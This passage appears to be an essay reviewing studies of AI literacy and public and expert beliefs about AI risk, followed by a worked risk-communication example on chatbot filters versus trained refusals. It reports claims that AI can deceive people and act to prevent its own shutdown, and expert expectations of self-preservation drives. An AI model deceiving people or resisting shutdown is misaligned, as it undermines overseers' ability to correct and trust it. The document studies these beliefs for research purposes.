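| Advanced AI is very likely to cause significant harm without proper safeguards | 67% | 52% | 30% |
| Creating abundance is a good reason to build it | 71% | 67% | 54% |
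| Ending disease, ageing and death is a good reason to build it | 55% | 60% | 55% |

A person can agree that extinction would be a good reason to stop and still think it will never happen, so the question about significant harm is the better measure of acceptance. Low scorers were also less enthusiastic about several benefits, perhaps because they had fewer firm opinions of any kind about AI. But that can't explain everything, because high scorers were on average 25 percentage points more likely than low scorers to accept a risk of superhuman AI as a reason not to build it, and only 8 points more likely to accept a benefit as a reason to build it.

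### A knowledge test that includes safety claims

The main weakness of this evidence is that the test counted two safety claims as right answers, that AI can already deceive people and that it can already act to prevent its own shutdown. Just under half of Americans answered the deception question correctly, and fewer answered the shutdown question correctly. Someone with 10 right answers on the other 14 items would be a high scorer if they accepted both claims and a moderate scorer if they accepted neither. The score therefore partly measures whether people accept safety claims, so higher scorers are bound to accept more of them.

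These two facts reasonably count as knowledge, but some people may have got them right only because they already thought AI was dangerous. Rescoring the test without those two items would show how much of the gap remains. The institute's campaigning matters most in the choice of items, because that choice determined who counted as well informed.

Another right answer was that AI can't feel genuine emotions. High scorers therefore tended to believe that AI can scheme but can't feel. In Gray's terms, they saw it as having Agency without Experience. Most safety arguments are based on this view of AI, so the test may have measured how people picture AI as much as how many facts they knew.

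Low scorers most often said the technology companies developing advanced AI should decide whether and how to build it, while high scorers preferred international scientific organisations. For guidance on safety, low scorers trusted company executives and engineers about as much as university researchers, and 26% of high scorers trusted nobody.

People who rated their own knowledge of AI as advanced or expert resembled the low scorers, with 46% supporting unrestricted development of advanced AI, compared with 39% of low scorers. A pollster who only asked people to rate their own knowledge might conclude that learning about AI makes people more relaxed about it. The gap between confidence and knowledge in the Rutgers survey could explain the resemblance. But 52% of people who work in AI also supported unrestricted development, and many of them presumably know a great deal that this test didn't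 cover, though their jobs also depend on AI.

### Experts with two views of AI

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Their answers clustered around two views. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced AIs to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

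The two groups also differed in what they had read. Field asked about scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field also asked about instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew of it were less likely to think that future AIs will be tools without goals (29% against 41%).

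Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with it, but the evidence is thin. Only 23% of respondents knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, so the 15% is three or four people. It's also unclear whether familiarity or concern came first, since people who already fear losing control of AI have more reason to read about how to keep control.

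Other kinds of knowledge were not associated with greater concern. The most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning methods. And 51% of respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, although 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, the usual argument for that conclusion, or had only heard of it. Many people therefore accepted the conclusion without knowing the argument.

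The survey also contained a small experiment in which respondents read one of four passages, including an explanation of alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a magazine article that mentioned neither superhuman AI nor extinction. None of the passages changed their views significantly. Field takes this as a sign of settled worldviews, but only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

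Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Those already interested in AI safety were probably more likely to answer, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. Self-selection might also have made the two clusters look more distinct, if people with no strong view didn't respond.

### Less knowledge, more enthusiasm and more fear

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found in seven studies that people (and in one case countries) with less knowledge of AI were generally more receptive to using it. Yet 64% of an online sample predicted the opposite, and all 36 insurance executives the researchers asked would aim AI products at well-informed customers.

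Tully and colleagues think AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. When a program predicts which jokes people will find funny, someone who knows about pattern matching can see how it might do so without a sense of humour, while someone who doesn't may be awed. In a representative sample of 1,006 Americans, low scorers agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and these answers statistically explained part of their greater receptivity.

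The last study gives this explanation its best support. Low scorers were again more willing to let AI do tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial, but high scorers were more willing to let it do related tasks that don't, such as checking a news outlet's facts. The researchers measured people's knowledge and did not try to change it, so they can't show that teaching people about AI would make it less appealing.

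Wanting to use AI is also different from believing it is safe. In one study of 1,000 people, low scorers were slightly more receptive to AI and also more afraid of outcomes such as AI turning against humans. Both relationships were weak, with correlations of about 0.07 and 0.11 according to the published statistics.

The finding about fear seems to contradict the Future of Life Institute's poll, in which low scorers worried less. The difference may come from the tests, because Tully and colleagues based theirs on a general list of AI skills and concepts. The questions also differed, and someone can fear AI without having decided that extinction is a good reason not to build it.

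One finding bears on trust in assurances from AI labs. Across 27 countries, people in places with less AI expertise were more likely to say they trusted companies that use AI as much as they trusted other companies. But countries differ in many other ways, and companies that use AI don't necessarily build it.

Nobody appears to have repeated the whole set of studies, but *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalysed one of them, in which 401 people reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tool. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 32% lower odds of having used tools such as image generators or AI health apps. The relationship was weaker for writing assistants such as ChatGPT, and its statistical significance depended on which other factors the analysis controlled for.

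Careless respondents could produce the same pattern. Someone who picks one of the five answers at random will claim to have used any given tool 80% of the time. That is far above the true rate for the less common tools, each of which at most 35% of people had used, but close to the rate for writing assistants, which about two-thirds had used. The same person would do badly on the knowledge test. An attention check at the start of the survey should have removed some of these people, but perhaps not all.

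### Teaching experiments

To find out whether learning about AI changes people's beliefs, researchers have to teach some people and not others. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had 141 people act as a language model in training by guessing the next token, imitating sample answers, and picking whichever of two responses would earn more reward. Another 133 people watched a video about the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them to give to charity, hand over money for no particular cause, or book a featured hotel.

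The odds that the chatbot succeeded were 42% lower among people who had done the tutorial. But the tutorial also included examples of manipulation and had people compose persuasive messages, so knowing how training works may not explain the difference. The chatbot also succeeded less often when it asked for charity donations. Fan and colleagues note that, among people who paid, those who had done the tutorial gave more to the charity and less to the chatbot with no cause, but these averages leave out everyone who refused. If the tutorial simply made people harder to persuade, it could also make them reject a sound warning about AI.

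Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, perhaps because both the tutorial and the video discussed AI's limitations. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment on health information, found that explaining the risks of language models lowered people's trust but made them no more confident about when to rely on the models. One participant concluded that AI "can not be trusted", while others thought the risks mainly concerned other people. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that even a short warning before a conversation can make people more resistant to a chatbot's political arguments.

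We often learn less from evaluations of whole courses. *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (2025) asked 145 participants to rate their skills before and after a university course, but collected both ratings after it ended. Ratings rose on all ten questions, but people who have just finished a course have a reason to remember knowing little beforehand. *The World of AI* (2025) asked engineering students how effectively their course had helped them overcome fears of losing jobs to AI, which assumes that they had such fears and that the course helped.

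These studies report on persuasion, trust, attitudes and self-rated skill, which can all change while people's views on whether AI could escape human control stay the same. The closest evidence on those views is still the experiment by Hou and colleagues, in which people who read several pages explaining language models ended up more inclined to believe in loss of control than people who read about recommendation systems. Kestin and Soares also found that relative newcomers changed their views most at the Harvard event, but the speaker there was arguing for a conclusion as well as explaining the technology.

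### Choosing which errors to correct

Teachers can't correct every mistaken belief about AI, so they have to choose. Researchers who study how to inform the public about hazards developed a method for this in the 1990s, called the mental models approach. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001), in *Our Mental Models Approach*, complain that people who write about risks usually ask experts what the public should hear, without finding out what the public already believes or needs to decide. Their method has five steps:

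1. Draw the experts' understanding as an influence diagram, in which arrows show how each factor affects the outcome of a decision.
2. Interview people from the intended audience with open questions, and compare their ideas with the diagram.
3. Use a questionnaire to find out how common each belief is.
4. Write a message about the gaps and errors that matter most for the decision.
5. Test the message on similar people, revise it and test it again.

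*Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of radon, a radioactive gas that can build up in houses. In interviews, people assumed that radon contaminated a home for a long time, like toxic waste, when the problem is easy to fix. A homeowner who thinks the damage is permanent has little reason to test for radon, and a lecture on radioactivity wouldn't change that.

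Few researchers have tested whether the approach works. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a review based on searches from 2014, found more than 100 studies that used the approach but only 12 that tested the resulting message, five of them with random assignment. Most found that people's knowledge improved. Three measured attitudes, and in two of those the message changed them no more than the comparison material did.

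Knowledge and behaviour don't always change together. In one study, young women learned no more about sexually transmitted diseases from a video than from printed material, but those who saw the printed material were twice as likely to be diagnosed with one later. A message about AI might similarly change what people do without changing their scores on a knowledge test, or the reverse.

### A worked example: the removable filter

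Suppose a school is choosing between a company's chatbot app and a free copy of the same model to run on its own computers. Some staff think alignment is a filter that can be removed to leave a neutral model, which is one of the misconceptions Lin describes.

The experts' diagram would have an arrow from training to the model's weights and another from the weights to the answer the model drafts. A separate arrow would lead from the company's outside filters to what a pupil finally sees. To draw the diagram accurately, the experts would have to know what changes when developers add or remove the extra training but leave the outside filters alone, which is a question Lin recommends asking.

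Interviewers would then ask the staff what happens when a chatbot refuses a request, and what somebody would have to do to stop it refusing. Imagine that a questionnaire finds two common errors. 60% of staff think that an "uncensored" copy is the neutral original, and 30% think that the app's filters come with the download. If correcting the belief about the neutral original would change the choice of 5% of the people who hold it, that correction matters to 3% of the staff (0.6 × 0.05). If correcting the belief about the download would change the choice of 40% of those who hold it, that correction matters to 12% (0.3 × 0.4). The message should therefore start with the less common error. It might read:

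> The app protects pupils in two ways. The company trained the model to refuse some requests, and separate filters block others. A downloaded copy of the model keeps the training but may not have the filters. Other people can also retrain a copy to refuse less, so it helps to know who made yours.

Researchers would test this by showing the message to a random half of the staff and asking everyone which version they would choose and why. They should also check for overcorrection, because a reader who learns that alignment is part of the weights might decide that it is permanent. Lin rejects that idea too, saying that DeepSeek-R1's censorship isn't an "immutable essence of the model".

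Which error matters depends on the decision. A voter considering whether companies should be free to publish their models' weights needs to know how easily outsiders can undo the training, but this hardly matters to a school that gets its copy from a source it trusts.

The approach assumes that experts can agree on a diagram. They largely can for radon, and probably can for filters and weights. But Field's respondents would draw very different diagrams to show whether an advanced AI might resist being switched off. Anyone who wrote a message treating one of those diagrams as correct would be taking sides in a dispute among experts.

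### Does "it only predicts the next word" help?

People who teach the public about chatbots often say that chatbots only predict the next word. This corrects the idea that chatbots look up their answers, because a system that predicts text can write a plausible sentence that nobody has checked. Chen and colleagues found that a short video on how models generate text made people less likely to accept self-contradictory answers, so the lesson seems useful to someone checking facts.

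A listener could reasonably infer from the word "only" in the slogan that a chatbot can do nothing except write, forget that other software may carry out its output as commands, and dismiss a warning about AI taking harmful actions. The slogan would then have corrected the listener's mistake about where answers come from but caused a new one about what the system can do. Chen and colleagues didn't ask about warnings, so we don't know how often this happens.

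Fan's tutorial doesn't use the word "only", because it also covers the later training that rewards some answers over others. But in the tutorial, people imagine *being* the model, with a reward that rises when they choose well. Some may conclude that a chatbot wants its reward, which would move them towards the intentional picture. Fan and colleagues didn't measure this.

A teacher could instead say that a chatbot writes by predicting the next word, and that other software may act on what it writes. To compare this version with the slogan, researchers could ask people to predict whether a chatbot will give the same answer to the same question twice, and whether one connected to an email account could send a message its user never asked for. If both versions improve predictions about repeated answers but the slogan makes people wrongly rule out the email, teachers should drop the word "only".
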